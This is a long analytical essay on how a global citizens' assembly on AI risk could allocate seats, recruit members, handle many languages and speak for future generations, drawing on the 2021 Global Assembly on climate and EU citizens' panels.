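Giving host-state residents the same chance of a seat as anyone else is easier to defend to everyone. The organisers could run a separate American panel to consider the assembly's proposals and take them to Congress. The assembly itself would include only four Americans, so publishing their votes separately would reveal little about American opinion.

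### Rotating and reserved seats

Rotation gives countries that miss out on one assembly a seat in a later one. If five assemblies of 100 people met in turn, with a new lottery for each, the United Kingdom's chance of missing all five would fall to about 1.5%. The Marshall Islands would still wait more than 2,000 assemblies on average for a seat, so small countries need a fixed rota.

The 174 states too small for a full seat could share about 32 seats this way. If they took equal turns, each would send someone to every fifth or sixth assembly. With one assembly a year, a country could miss five years of AI development. Thailand, with 72 million people, would wait as long as Tuvalu, with 9,000. A country's turn might also come in a year when the assembly discussed something of little importance to it. A rota could instead give larger countries more frequent turns, but the smallest would then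 wait even longer.

Reserved seats guarantee a group a place every time. The 37 UN members with fewer than a million people have a total of 12 million residents, enough for 0.15 of a seat. Reserving one seat for them would give them about seven times their proportional share but take only one seat from everybody else. But the 37 include countries as different as Monaco and the Solomon Islands, and whoever filled the seat would know little about most of the others. Giving each country its own seat would solve that problem but use up more than a third of the assembly.

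For Indigenous peoples, who fills the reserved seats matters as much as how many there are. Organisers could draw lots among people who identify as Indigenous, which treats them like other members but gives nobody a mandate. Or they could ask Indigenous organisations to nominate someone, who would then have some authority and a network to report back to. But the nominee would represent an interest, while the other members are supposed to speak for themselves. The others might defer to her on every Indigenous question or discount her as a lobbyist.

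Once some groups have reserved seats, others will ask for them, including people who want seats on behalf of future generations, and each reserved seat reduces everyone else's chance in the lottery. Organisers can limit this by reserving seats only for groups that the ordinary draw would almost certainly miss and that know something relevant no other member is likely to know. The Marshall Islands would meet both conditions. Groups with little distinctive to say could still send a non-voting witness to describe their experience to the whole assembly.

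## Finding and recruiting the participants

A national panel usually starts from a list of voters or postal addresses. Nobody has such a list for the whole world, and organisers could not make one by joining national lists, because some countries have no reliable register and few governments would give theirs to a foreign organisation. Censuses and electoral registers also tend to miss refugees, nomads, migrants and homeless people. The organisers of the 2021 climate assembly did not use these sources for that reason, according to Participedia's *Global Assembly on the Climate & Ecological Crisis* (2022), an entry in a user-edited database of public participation.

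### The location lottery

The organisers instead used a location lottery, which draws points on a map with probability proportional to population. An area with two million residents is twice as likely to be drawn as an area with one million. Organisers then look for participants near each point, without needing anyone's name or address. The method still depends on the census, because population maps are based largely on census counts.

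Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* describes how this worked in 2021:

1. An algorithm drew 100 points from a NASA database of population density.
2. The organisers looked for a "community host" near each point, such as a library, sports club or faith group.
3. Each host found about four to six local people willing to take part. Together they formed a pool of 675.
4. A second lottery chose one person for each point, so that the whole group matched the world's population on several quotas.

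The points fell in 49 countries and territories. None fell in Haiti, the Bahamas or the Pacific islands, all of which are highly exposed to climate change.

The quotas covered geography, gender, age, education and attitude to climate change. Curato and colleagues compare the final group with the organisers' targets, which came from global population data and a UN opinion survey.

| Characteristic | Target | Members |
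|---|---|---|
| Female | 49.6% | 50% |
| Aged under 25 | 20.6% | 20% |
| Aged 25–39 | 30.1% | 31% |
| Aged 40–59 | 31.1% | 32% |
| Aged 60 or over | 18.1% | 17% |
| Never attended school, or left before 12 | 32.5% | 32% |
| Left school aged 12–19 | 51.5% | 47% |
| Left education aged 20 or over | 16.0% | 21% |
| Considers climate change a global crisis | 58.9% | 60% |
| Does not | 33.1% | 32% |
| Doesn't know | 8.0% | 8% |

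The match is close, although people with a long education got about five seats too many. (The age targets leave out children under 15.) The table doesn't show whether the members were typical in other ways, such as in how many lived in cities or already knew a campaign group.

### The local host's choice

Most members came from within 200 kilometres of their point. A circle of that radius covers about 126,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of England, and can contain tens of millions of people. After the lottery determined the circle, the host chose the few people in it who could get the seat.

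In its *Terms of Reference for Community Hosts*, the Global Assembly told hosts to recruit in the street or door to door, find equal numbers of men and women, and include a range of ages, incomes and views on climate change. Another rule required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a candidate. Curato and colleagues found that several hosts had not followed it. Some members called their host a friend, or had met the host at a language course or through work for a civil society group.

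The hosts had good reasons for this. Covid-19 lockdowns prevented many of them from knocking on doors, and some worked far from their point. Others thought it dangerous to approach strangers in a city with a lot of crime. "Maybe in Europe you can do it, but here, no," said one host in Latin America. In a small community, the host may know everyone anyway.

Still, people with contacts in civil society had a better chance of a seat than their neighbours. This bias could be worse in an assembly on AI, because the organisers' list of suitable hosts included co-working spaces and innovation hubs. Such a host's contacts probably use AI more than their neighbours and may like it more, even if they match every quota for age and education. Organisers could limit the host's discretion by choosing a random starting street and telling the recruiter to call at, say, every tenth door. That would not help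 where knocking on doors is unsafe.

The food assembly of 2026 kept the hosts but changed the first lottery. According to Global Citizens' Assembly, the algorithm capped the number of places in each country and UN region and required at least 60 countries. It also slightly favored places vulnerable to climate change, which responds to a weakness that the evaluators had identified in 2021. Hosts had to find more candidates, so the second lottery drew from a larger pool. But if a host knew all of the candidates, the extra ones may have added little variety.

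### Quotas and unequal chances

National organisers leave less to a local recruiter. Sortition Foundation (2025), a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, holds its second lottery among people who reply to invitations sent to households. Only 2.5% of invitations to the Swiss assembly on AI produced a volunteer. Volunteers differ from everyone else, so organisers need quotas, which give some volunteers a better chance of being chosen than others.

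Suppose 14 people volunteer for a panel of four, which must have two women and two men, and also two people from the city and two from the countryside.

| Volunteers | Number | Chance if the panel has one of each kind | Chance if the lowest is as high as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| City women | 6 | 17% | 20% |
| City men | 4 | 25% | 20% |
| Rural women | 2 | 50% | 40% |
| Rural men | 2 | 50% | 60% |

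Without quotas, everyone would have a 29% chance. With them, ten city volunteers compete for two seats, so their average chance is 20%.

A panel of two city men and two rural women would also meet both quotas, but an organiser who always chose such a panel would give city women no chance of being selected. This example illustrates two criticisms made in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020): the selection algorithms then in use did not guarantee volunteers any minimum chance, and quotas for women and for young people did not ensure enough young women. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) points out that quotas for every combination of traits would soon outnumber the seats.

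In 2021 Bailey Flanigan and colleagues published a better method in *Nature*. Their algorithms look for panels that meet the quotas, give each panel a probability, and adjust those probabilities until the volunteers' chances of being selected are as equal as the quotas allow. A lottery then picks one panel. In the example, the organiser could choose one person of each kind 80% of the time, and two city women and two rural men the other 20%. That raises the lowest chance of being selected from 17% to 20%, as the last column shows.

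The same change widens the gap between rural men and rural women, so the best lottery depends on how organisers measure equality. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that the method works with many such measures. Unequal chances also encourage manipulation. If one of the city men pretended to live in the countryside, his chance would rise from 20% to 44%. A quota for opinions on AI would be easier to cheat, because organisers can check an address but not whether someone really wants AI developers to stop.

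Different lotteries can also give each volunteer the same chance of being chosen as before. The organiser could choose two city women and two rural men 60% of the time, and two city men and two rural women the other 40%. Everyone would have the chances in the last column, but no panel would include all four kinds of people. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes spreading the probability as evenly as possible over the permitted panels, while keeping individual chances at the level the organisers want. In the example, about three-quarters of the panels would then have one person of each kind.

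All this makes a lottery fairer to people who volunteer. To be fair to the whole population, organisers also need to know how likely each kind of person was to volunteer. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias* estimates this from survey data and gives volunteers a better chance of selection if people like them seldom volunteer. In a location lottery, though, each place has one seat, so a candidate's average chance is one in four if the host found four people and one in ten if the host found ten. Anyone the host never approached has no chance, whatever algorithm the organisers use.

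### Online panels and AI users

Online recruitment is much quicker and doesn't need a local host. Survey companies keep panels of people who have signed up to answer questions, often for money, and can fill simple quotas within days. An AI company can invite its users even faster. But both methods miss people who are offline, who are more likely to be poor, old or rural and to have little schooling.

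| Source of participants | Who is most likely to be missing |
|---|---|
| Location lottery with local hosts | People outside the host's network, or in places too dangerous for recruiters |
| Invitations to random households | People without a fixed address, and the large majority who don't reply |
| Online survey panel | People who are offline, read with difficulty or have never joined a panel |
| Users of an AI product | All people who are offline, avoid AI or live where the company offers no service |

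About 35% of the Global Assembly's members in 2021 were not fully literate, according to Participedia. The assembly had told hosts to translate the materials and, for members who couldn't read, to make recordings in a dialect they understood. A written online survey would have excluded many of these members. An AI interviewer that could speak their languages might include some of them, if they had a phone and a connection.

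Users of AI products are a particularly poor sample for a question about slowing AI down, because people who object to the technology are less likely to have an account. Organisers could still collect arguments from these users, or recruit some members of an assembly from among them and find the rest offline.

### What weighting can correct

Weighting gives more influence to answers from groups that a sample under-represents. If women are 30% of respondents but half the population, each woman's answer can count for more than each man's. This works well when the women who answered resemble those who didn't.

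Weighting works badly when few people from a group took part. To correct the regional imbalance in Anthropic's interviews of December 2025, each sub-Saharan African's answer would have to count about 35 times as much as each North American's. About 2,000 Africans with Claude accounts would then represent more than a billion people, many of whom have never used the internet. Weighting cannot correct for the absence of offline people if the sample includes none of them.

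Bias is hardest to correct when people's views on the topic affect whether they volunteer. Suppose 40% of a population want AI developers to stop, but distrust of the organisers makes them half as likely to volunteer as everyone else. Out of 1,000 people invited, 20 of the 400 who want a stop volunteer, compared with 60 of the other 600. Only 25% of the volunteers then want a stop. If these proportions are the same in every sex, age and education group, weighting by those characteristics will leave the figure at 25%. The bias could also go the other way if frightened people were especially keen to be heard.

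A quota for opinions can help, but organisers need a reliable estimate of what the population thinks, and comparable polls on stopping AI development are scarce. They also need a question that people can answer. Many members of the 2021 assembly felt they knew too little about climate change to answer meaningfully about a "climate crisis", and people who have barely heard of AI would have the same difficulty. Even a correct quota might miss the people with the strongest objections, because those who agree to spend weeks with the organisers may hold milder versions of the same view.

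In an assembly, weighting can change only the count of votes. It can't supply an argument that nobody was there to make.

### Pay, connections and care

The 2021 organisers paid each member $600, or just under $9 for each hour of the sessions. This was two months' income for someone who lived on $10 a day, but in a rich country the hourly rate could be less than the minimum wage. Members in poor or dangerous places also had higher costs, and some spent the money on equipment or a safe place to take part. Curato and colleagues question whether equal pay was fair. Organisers could pay everyone the same for their time and cover these costs separately.

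Paying people to take part doesn't always free them from work. An employee with a contract may be able to take a day off, but a casual labourer who misses a day may not get hired again, and a farmer who misses the right day for planting can lose a season's crop. Some members gave up sleep to attend, and evening video calls woke small children.

Hosts provided devices, internet access and a companion to help during the sessions. One woman in South America still had to ride 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her host in the next village, then ride back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. In South Asia, a member's brother-in-law complained to her husband that she came home late.

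The support seems to have worked for people who got a seat. The organisers filled 99 of the 100 places, and 98 members stayed to the end, according to Global Assembly (2022). Those figures leave out people who turned the host down because they had a baby or a second job. Organisers could learn more about these people by asking recruiters to record each refusal and its reason. Organisers could also ask members when they are free before fixing the timetable, as the evaluators suggest.

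### Safety under authoritarian governments

The 2021 lottery picked 18 places in China, two in Russia and one each in Iran, Myanmar, Syria and Cuba. Some hosts under authoritarian governments found it hard to approach strangers about an online political event. Organisers could ask such a government for permission, but officials may then want to approve the host or the candidates. Recruiting without permission could get the people recruited into trouble. A host that can work openly may also avoid inviting anyone who criticises the state.

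Participants are still at risk after recruitment. In 2021 the organisers' instructions asked hosts for portraits of their participants and photographs of the sessions, which could identify someone whose government disliked what she said. The evaluators were more careful, keeping the members they interviewed anonymous and withholding the names of interviewers they had hired, because those names would have revealed the members' countries.

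AI could be a more sensitive subject than climate change, particularly in China. A Chinese member who wanted foreign inspectors to enter Chinese laboratories would have to say so in front of a host, a translator and a notetaker. Organisers could let members use pseudonyms, refuse photographs and leave at any time without giving a reason. If Iran, for example, has only one member, a table of votes by country would reveal how she voted, so organisers should group her vote with those of a larger region.

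If they cannot protect a member adequately, it would be better to leave the seat empty and explain why. For Iran, that would empty one seat, but for China it would empty about 17 in 100 and leave the larger host state with no members in the assembly.

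## Deliberating in many languages

Most members of a worldwide assembly cannot talk to one another without help. Defenders of a bounded public use this as an argument against a global one, since citizens of the same state usually share a language. According to forum.lu's *Multilingual Deliberative Democracy*, the political theorist Alan Patten thinks a democracy can do without a common language if bilingual people, translators and interpreters can connect its citizens. James Fishkin, who invented deliberative polling, drew a similar conclusion from Tomorrow's Europe, which brought together 362 randomly selected people from across the EU for a weekend. A global assembly has to work in more languages, usually with less money.

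### Local translators around an English centre

The 2021 climate assembly used English as its "global exchange language". Curato and colleagues report that members spoke at least 13 languages and that 64% needed a translator. Experts and organisers wrote in English, and hosts, facilitators and notetakers had to know it. If a farmer in Peru wanted to answer a farmer in India, her translator put the reply into English and his translator put that into his language.

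Translation takes time. Suppose everyone in a three-hour session speaks for the same amount of time, and turning a statement into English takes as long as making it. With 64% of members needing a translator, members would have about 110 minutes (180/1.64) for their own words. Translators often saved time by shortening what they heard. One evaluator watched members talk at length and translators reduce it to a sentence, without the stories or the nuance. A South Asian member who understood Hindi heard a translator express opinions that the woman beside him had not expressed.

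Local translators let the assembly include people whom no professional service would have covered. The hosts did much of the extra work, and some texted running translations to members on WhatsApp. But several members felt intimidated because they spoke no English, and said that English speakers seemed to dominate. This evidence comes from interviews rather than measurements of how long each person spoke.

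English speakers also had a head start on written tasks. In one session, members had to compare the results of COP26 with their own declaration, using a machine-translated spreadsheet. An English-speaking member objected that she could read the original and had followed the news coverage, while others were seeing the material for the first time. The facilitator let everyone answer later on WhatsApp.

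The evaluators recommend common standards for hiring and training translators. They also favour "political translation", in which the translator steps in when others in the discussion ignore or misunderstand someone. CORDIS's *Multilingual democracy found in translation* describes research on social movements that found this practice can make decisions more inclusive. The practice also gives the translator more power over what a member appears to say, so organisers would need a second speaker of the language to check some of the recordings.

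### Professional interpreters

The European Union can afford better interpretation. Its citizens' panels bring about 150 people together for three weekends, and members listen through headphones in any of 24 official languages. Those languages make 24 × 23 = 552 directions of translation, too many to staff. In Missions Publiques' *Multilingualism, a condition for keeping democracy alive*, Colin Scicluna, deputy head of the European Commission's interpretation service, explains that interpreters therefore work in relay. One might turn Maltese into English, and another might turn the English into Finnish. If everything went through a single pivot language, such as English, 46 directions would be enough, but each relay adds a delay and another chance of error.

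DemocracyNext's *Randomly selected people find common cause in 24 languages* (2026) describes a panel held in late 2025. Each small group had about a dozen members who used three or four languages between them. The groups stayed the same throughout, so members worked closely with fewer people than in a monolingual assembly, where organisers usually reshuffle the tables. A panel costs about €1.5 million, or €10,000 per member, and an official said interpretation costs no more than items such as travel and accommodation. To save money, the Commission holds one of the three weekends online. An Estonian interpreter said members then speak less and struggle to edit a document together. A wholly online global assembly would have these problems at every session.

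*Using the Conference on the Future of Europe* (2025) looks more closely at who gets to speak. Its sole author observed one of the EU's first panels, in 2021. Facilitators sometimes spent half an hour sorting out equipment and language problems before a discussion. A 77-year-old Hungarian was cut off from his group when his equipment failed. During breaks, when there was no interpretation, people mostly stayed with others who spoke their language.

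But interpretation also made some exchanges more equal. Speakers had to slow down and wait their turn, and the interpreters' even voices hid anger and sarcasm, so loud or eloquent people lost some of their advantage. The conversation was also duller, and participants described "listening fatigue". The study recommends counting contributions by language, which would show whether the effect is real.

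Writing proposals was harder than talking. Facilitators typed them into a spreadsheet that Google Translate put into the group's other languages. A French speaker's *égalité* (equality) went through an interpreter, a Romanian facilitator and the software, and came back as *émancipation*. One facilitator said a proposal that was good in English should be satisfactory. Members who read English well could therefore check the English version, which mattered most.

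### Groups that share a language

In 2026 the city of Esch-sur-Alzette, in Luxembourg, convened 40 residents chosen by lot. At first, the facilitators seated speakers of different languages together and had them translate for one another. DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* (2026) reports that this slowed the conversation and made some members reluctant to speak. After the first session, the facilitators grouped members by language. A phone on each table ran Dembrane, an AI tool that transcribed and summarised the discussion. Members corrected the summary, and the tool translated it for the other groups.

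DemocracyNext helped design the assembly, so its favourable account is not independent. The arrangement is still promising for a global assembly, at least for some languages. A Spanish-speaking table could include a Mexican, a Colombian and a Spaniard. But nearly all the Mandarin speakers would come from China, so they would hear few foreign views, and a member who criticised the Chinese government would have to do so in front of compatriots. If only one member spoke Quechua, that member would have no table to join.

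Organisers could reduce these problems by alternating the two formats, as the political scientist Laurie Boussaguet recommends. Members could work out their ideas in their own language, then defend them in a mixed group with interpreters.

### Live machine translation

Machine translation would make mixed-language groups much cheaper. EUCOMMEET, an EU research project, tried automated translation and moderation with about 400 people in five countries. The project was still analysing the effect on deliberation when CORDIS described it in *Creating citizen spaces to encourage democratic engagement*. Isernia (2025) reported in *The EUCOMMEET Project* that many participants soon dropped out and that multilingual deliberation needed more study.

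A smaller trial measured how often live translation goes wrong. For *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings*, Čechovič, Komorníková and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to talk online for about half an hour without using a common language. Annotators then reviewed 14 two-person meetings and marked an average of nine misunderstandings per review.

| Cause of misunderstanding | Share |
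|---|---|
| Translation error | 36.5% |
| Ordinary misunderstanding that could happen in one language | 29.7% |
| Technical fault | 19.4% |
| Delay | 14.4% |

The speakers seemed not to notice 43% of the misunderstandings. The researchers also asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to find the misunderstandings from a transcript. It found 77% of them, but more than half of its warnings were false. In a meeting with nine misunderstandings, that would mean about seven correct warnings and eight false ones.

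The volunteers came mainly from the researchers' own contacts. Newer systems would probably make fewer errors, but this software translated all speech into English and then into the listener's language, so English was central, as it was in the 2021 assembly. It offered about 200 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

Translation tools are weaker for languages that people seldom write. *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026), which studied online comments in Luxembourgish, calls machine translation from Luxembourgish uneven and warns that it may alter subtle signs of a writer's attitude. The researchers had to correct mistranslated names of countries and languages, as well as errors caused by unusual spelling and missing capitals. Estonian has the support of EU institutions, but the Estonian interpreter still recalled a machine translating "foot and mouth disease" as "football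 and infantry".

The error in her example is at least obvious. Scicluna worries more about plausible mistakes, because nobody questions them. He also finds that AI has trouble following speakers who jump between subjects, as members of citizens' panels often do. His service would lose work if machines replaced interpreters, but the share of errors that went unnoticed in the Czech trial supports his concern.

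Even an accurate translation can be hard to follow. In *Spatial Audio Rendering for Real-Time Speech Translation in Virtual Meetings* (Geleta, Sodoma and Gamper, 2025), 47 listeners heard scripted conversations with accurate English translations, delayed to imitate live software. Comprehension doubled when each translated voice seemed to come from the speaker's side of the screen. In live interpretation, the delay depends partly on grammar. Kannada, a language of southern India, puts the verb at the end of the sentence, so an interpreter may have to wait for it before starting the English.

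| Arrangement | Delay | Main cost | Who may speak less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local translators | Up to the length of each statement | Hosts' and translators' time | Members without English |
| Professional interpreters | Usually seconds, longer with relay | Interpreters and equipment | People whose equipment fails |
| Groups sorted by language | Little within a group | Facilitators for each language | Members with no group in their language |
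| Live machine translation | Usually seconds | Software, devices and checking | Speakers of poorly supported languages |

A global assembly will probably need both machine translation and human interpreters. Software could translate drafts between common languages, with people checking the results, while trained interpreters cover the discussions and the languages that software handles badly.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

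Even with accurate interpretation, members may be discussing different things. In English, AI safety usually means preventing accidents and unintended behaviour, while AI security means protection against attackers. The Chinese word *anquan* and the Spanish word *seguridad* cover both. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to signal more attention to crime and national security. The two names would be the same in a literal Spanish or Chinese translation.

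Members who voted to put *anquan* first might therefore want better defences against hackers, more reliable models or both. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 uses the word for dangers including data leaks, cyberattacks and AI that escapes human control. Its official English version calls them all safety risks, although an English speaker would probably call the first two security risks.

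Other terms are difficult because specialists have given ordinary words a technical meaning:

- **Alignment** means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The usual Chinese term, *duiqi*, literally means lining things up, and the Spanish *alineación* can also mean a football team's line-up.
- **Existential risk** means a danger of human extinction or permanent collapse. In Spanish, *riesgo existencial* may suggest a personal crisis to someone who has never met the technical term. Chinese writers have used both "risk to survival" and "risk to existence".
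- **Loss of control** implies that somebody had control and lost it. The Chinese *shikong* also describes skidding cars and unruly crowds, and it need not say who was supposed to be in charge.

People can also attach different experiences to a concept that translates easily. At the Conference on the Future of Europe, Swedes and Romanians repeatedly misunderstood each other about the welfare state.

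### Testing a translated question

Before the assembly meets, organisers can check how people understand a term. If they want to ask English and Spanish speakers how dangerous "loss of control" is, they should first write down what they mean without using the term, for example "the company that made an AI system can no longer stop or correct it".

The most common check on a translation is back-translation. One person translates the question into Spanish and another, who hasn't seen the original, translates it back. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) translated 71 debate motions from English into five other languages, then used one AI model to translate the 355 results back and another to check whether the meaning had survived. People then reviewed the doubtful cases. Back-translation catches gross errors, but it can miss differences in how people understand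 a phrase. "Loss of control" would become *pérdida de control* and return as "loss of control" even if the Spanish phrase made people think of car crashes.

Organisers can detect this with cognitive interviews, in which an interviewer asks perhaps 15 people in each language to explain the question in their own words and say how they reached an answer. If several Mexicans describe a self-driving car, the organisers can replace the phrase with their plain definition and test the question again. Gallup's trial of its AI questions showed that a few such conversations can uncover a lot.

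People may still use the answer scale differently. Researchers correct for this with anchoring vignettes, which are short stories that everyone rates in addition to answering the real question. The ratings below are invented and run from 1 (not dangerous) to 5 (extremely dangerous).

| What the person rates | Mexican | American |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives bad advice, and the company corrects it the next day | 2 | 1 |
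| An AI agent keeps working for a day after staff tell it to stop | 4 | 3 |
| A system copies itself abroad, and nobody can shut it down | 5 | 5 |
| The AI that companies are building now | 4 | 3 |

The Mexican respondent gives today's AI a higher number, but both respondents place it level with the agent that ignores an order to stop, so the apparent gap between them disappears. The method works only if both understand the stories the same way and each applies the same standard to the stories as to the real question.

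With several questions about the same worry and a few hundred respondents in each language, researchers can also test measurement invariance, which means that the questions work in the same way for both groups. They model the answer to each question as

answer = τ + λ × concern + random error

Here λ is how strongly the answer responds to a person's underlying concern, and τ is the answer expected from someone with no concern. Researchers first check that the questions group together in the same way in both languages. If each question also has the same λ in both, they can compare how concern changes with age, for example. To compare averages, they need τ to match too. Suppose λ is 1 in both languages, but τ is 1 in English and 2 in Spanish because the Spanish wording sounds more alarming. An English speaker and a Spanish speaker who both have a concern of 5 would then answer 6 and 7.

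An assembly of 100 is far too small for this test, so organisers would have to run it in a survey beforehand. A modest budget can cover cognitive interviews and vignettes.

### Bias in the briefing and the software

Good translation can't correct a booklet that covers the wrong subjects. In 2021, 85% of the climate assembly's members came from the Global South, but 60% of its central organising group came from richer countries. The organisers relied heavily on text because graphs, comics and animations were harder to translate, and this put members who read with difficulty at a disadvantage. A booklet on AI could have a similar bias. Landemore contrasts a Western emphasis on personal privacy and precaution with Africa and India's greater interest in economic development and national control of data. Writers in London might cover privacy at length and say little about dependence on foreign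 companies.

AI facilitators could add their own bias. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) proposes using AI to prompt reflection, moderate discussions and summarise thousands of comments, while leaving judgement to people. But summarising also requires judgement, because it involves deciding which comments make the same point.

The Economist compared 25 models with the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and the results are a reason for caution. Landemore adds that some models were more secular or more individualist than any society surveyed, and that the models tended to compress the world's moral diversity. A Nigerian member might argue that people have no right to create a mind because only God can. If the software filed her argument under "ethical concerns", other members would never hear her reason for wanting a ban.

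The comparison concerns the values that models seem to hold, but a secular model might still summarise a religious argument fairly. Organisers could test this by giving the software scripted discussions in several languages and asking native speakers which arguments the summaries left out. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a similar precaution in a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The project's organisers tried different ways of generating joint statements in Hebrew and Palestinian Arabic. Native speakers refined the machine-translated questions, and the organisers warned participants that translation could lose some meaning.

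An AI mediator that performs well may still not win people's trust. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reviews two studies. In one, people preferred group statements written by the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, to those written by human mediators. In the other, a survey of 1,850 Germans, people were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. An assembly on AI risk needs those sceptics, so it should at least offer them a human facilitator.

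### Whose list of dangers

Organisers who translate an English list of AI risks into 20 languages may learn only how people around the world react to that list. Terms such as "alignment" come from a small community of researchers, and a Kenyan who worries that foreign firms will own her country's medical data may not find that concern on the list.

Members could instead set the agenda themselves. The 2021 assembly partly allowed this, since Global Assembly says later speakers covered topics the members had suggested. But by then the members had already studied the organisers' booklet. The evaluators still recommended a more democratic way of setting the agenda.

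Leaving the choice of topics entirely to members can also produce gaps. The designers of the 2025 EU panel on fairness between generations limited the experts' role so that citizens could choose their own priorities. Pieter Vanhuysse, a political scientist who advised the panel, was surprised that it said so little about pensions and retirement age. In EUCOMMEET's online forums, participants drifted from the assigned subject to topics of personal interest. Members of an AI assembly might likewise never mention engineered viruses, because few of them had heard that AI could help make one.

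The objection is therefore a good reason to change the order of work, but not to leave out the experts. In the first session, before anyone sees a booklet, members could describe their hopes and fears about AI in their own language. Experts could then add dangers the members had missed, labelled as coming from the experts, and members could vote on which dangers to discuss. If a Hausa speaker's worry has no good English equivalent, the organisers can keep the Hausa phrase and explain it, as some English-language writers on China do with *anquan*.

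## Who speaks for future generations

People not yet born cannot add their worries to an assembly's agenda, even with the kind of help an interpreter gives a Hausa speaker. Yet some of the worst outcomes of frontier AI would fall mainly on them. If developers permanently lost control of systems that ran the economy or the armed forces, later generations would grow up under arrangements they could not change. If AI caused human extinction, there would be no later generations. The widest reading of the all-affected principle gives these people a claim to be heard now.

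Anyone who speaks for future generations is a proxy, a person or organisation that speaks for others who did not choose it. Living people can disown a proxy, as a Saami herder could if she disagreed with the Saami Council, but future people can neither authorise nor correct one. The political theorist Thompson (2010) points out in *Representing Future Generations* that the representatives will be gone by the time some of those they represent exist.

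Thompson argues that democracies favour the present because people prefer benefits now, politicians answer to living voters and want results before their terms end, and older voters outnumber younger ones. But he also sees some virtue in this bias, because it makes democracies less willing to sacrifice a living generation for a distant utopia. This reluctance matters for AI because a developer could use the promise of a great future to excuse a dangerous training run.

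### Whether later people can be harmed

Suppose the United States must choose between letting firms train larger models now and making them wait ten years. The choice would affect where people worked, whom they met and when they had children. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm, and so is a different person. After a century or two, almost nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other.

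The philosopher Derek Parfit called this puzzle the non-identity problem. If a country's fast AI training left the people of 2200 poorer and less free, but still glad to be alive, they could not complain that waiting would have been better for them, because they would never have been born if the country had waited.

One reply is to compare the two futures without asking whether any particular person is better off. Thompson accepts that something like human flourishing would then need representing, but he notes that ordinary political representation assumes identifiable constituents. Another reply is that people can be wronged by conditions that violate their rights, even if they would not otherwise exist. The puzzle also matters less for the near future, because today's toddlers may live to see 2100, and we know who they are, so a proxy can speak for them.

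Extinction raises a different difficulty, because no future people would exist to be worse off. Some philosophers hold that people who never come to exist have no claims and lose nothing. On their view, extinction would be terrible because it would kill everyone alive and end everything they hoped to pass on. Others count every good life that never happens as a loss.

Both views have uncomfortable results. If only people who will exist whatever we do have claims, the non-identity problem implies that hardly anyone in 2200 has a claim against us, however badly we leave the planet. If every possible life counts, a world of 200 billion people whose lives are barely worth living could be better than one of 10 billion who live very well. Thompson raises this objection against forms of utilitarianism based on maximising total welfare.

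### How far their numbers should count

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill defend longtermism, the view that making the distant future go better is tremendously important. Their argument starts from the number of future people, whom they expect to outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one. If humanity lasted another 500,000 years at the current rate of about 130 million births a year, 65 trillion people would be born, or nearly 8,000 for each person alive today. If a 100-seat assembly gave present and future people equal weight, everyone alive today would together hold about one-eightieth of a seat.

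The same arithmetic can outweigh any other consideration. A policy that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save an expected 65 million future lives, roughly the number of people who die worldwide each year. But nobody can measure a change that small. A developer could reply that faster AI would cut the danger from natural pandemics by two in a million, and the same method would then favor the developer. A proxy can argue that later people's basic interests matter without multiplying them by a guess about how many people there will be.

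The dispute about future generations makes no difference to some decisions about extinction risk, because extinction would also kill everyone alive. It matters more when living people would get most of the benefits of taking a risk and later people would bear most of the harm.

### Trustees of the power to decide

Thompson tries to avoid both the puzzle about identity and the guesswork about what later people will want. Under his idea of democratic trusteeship, living people act as trustees of the democratic process and protect later citizens' ability to make their own collective decisions. In the less demanding version, each generation should leave its successors at least as much of this ability as it has, and in the more demanding version, it should leave them as much as it can without reducing its own.

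A trustee of this kind only needs to ask whether the people of 2100 will be able to decide for themselves, not whether they will want national parks or a different voting system. This test works well for a lasting loss of control over AI, which would remove that ability whatever people wanted. It would also apply if a small group used AI to make itself impossible to remove from power.

The principle offers less guidance on extinction, because it assumes that a democratic state will have future citizens and doesn't explain why there should be any. It also does little to help weigh new drugs against higher unemployment. It is harder to apply in China, which has no competitive national democracy to pass on, although a Chinese trustee could still object to technology that made political change impossible.

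Thompson's model is the Roman tribune of the plebs, an official outside ordinary politics who could intervene on behalf of a class that had no other representation. He suggests that an expert commission or a citizens' assembly could play a similar role today. The experts would know more, but the assembly's members would be more like the ordinary citizens they represented.

John and MacAskill have a broader aim, which is to promote the well-being of future people as well as their power to decide. They propose four institutions:

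- **Research bodies within government** would report on long-term trends and on the likely effects of policies.
- **Futures assemblies** would be permanent citizens' assemblies of 50 to 250 people, who would serve for about two years, receive a high salary and give non-binding advice on behalf of future generations.
- **Posterity impact statements** would set out the long-term effects of proposed laws, much as environmental assessments do for building projects.
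- **An upper house for future generations** would have to approve every law. Its members would mostly be citizens chosen by lot, and their pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later.

The upper house's proponents call it speculative. Its pension scheme would be a particularly weak safeguard against catastrophe, because a member killed by a risk she had approved could not be penalized through her pension. For lesser mistakes, later officials would have to separate the effects of her votes from those of everything else that had happened since.

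Futures assemblies are closer to existing practice. John and MacAskill expect that ignoring them would damage a government's reputation, but the Belgian AI panel struggled to attract press coverage, which suggests that the damage can be small. Choosing members by lottery also produces a group that resembles the present population. The UN projects that Africans will be more than a third of the world's people in 2100, compared with 19% today, so an assembly for that period should probably have more African members than one for the present.

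### Commissioners and a UN declaration

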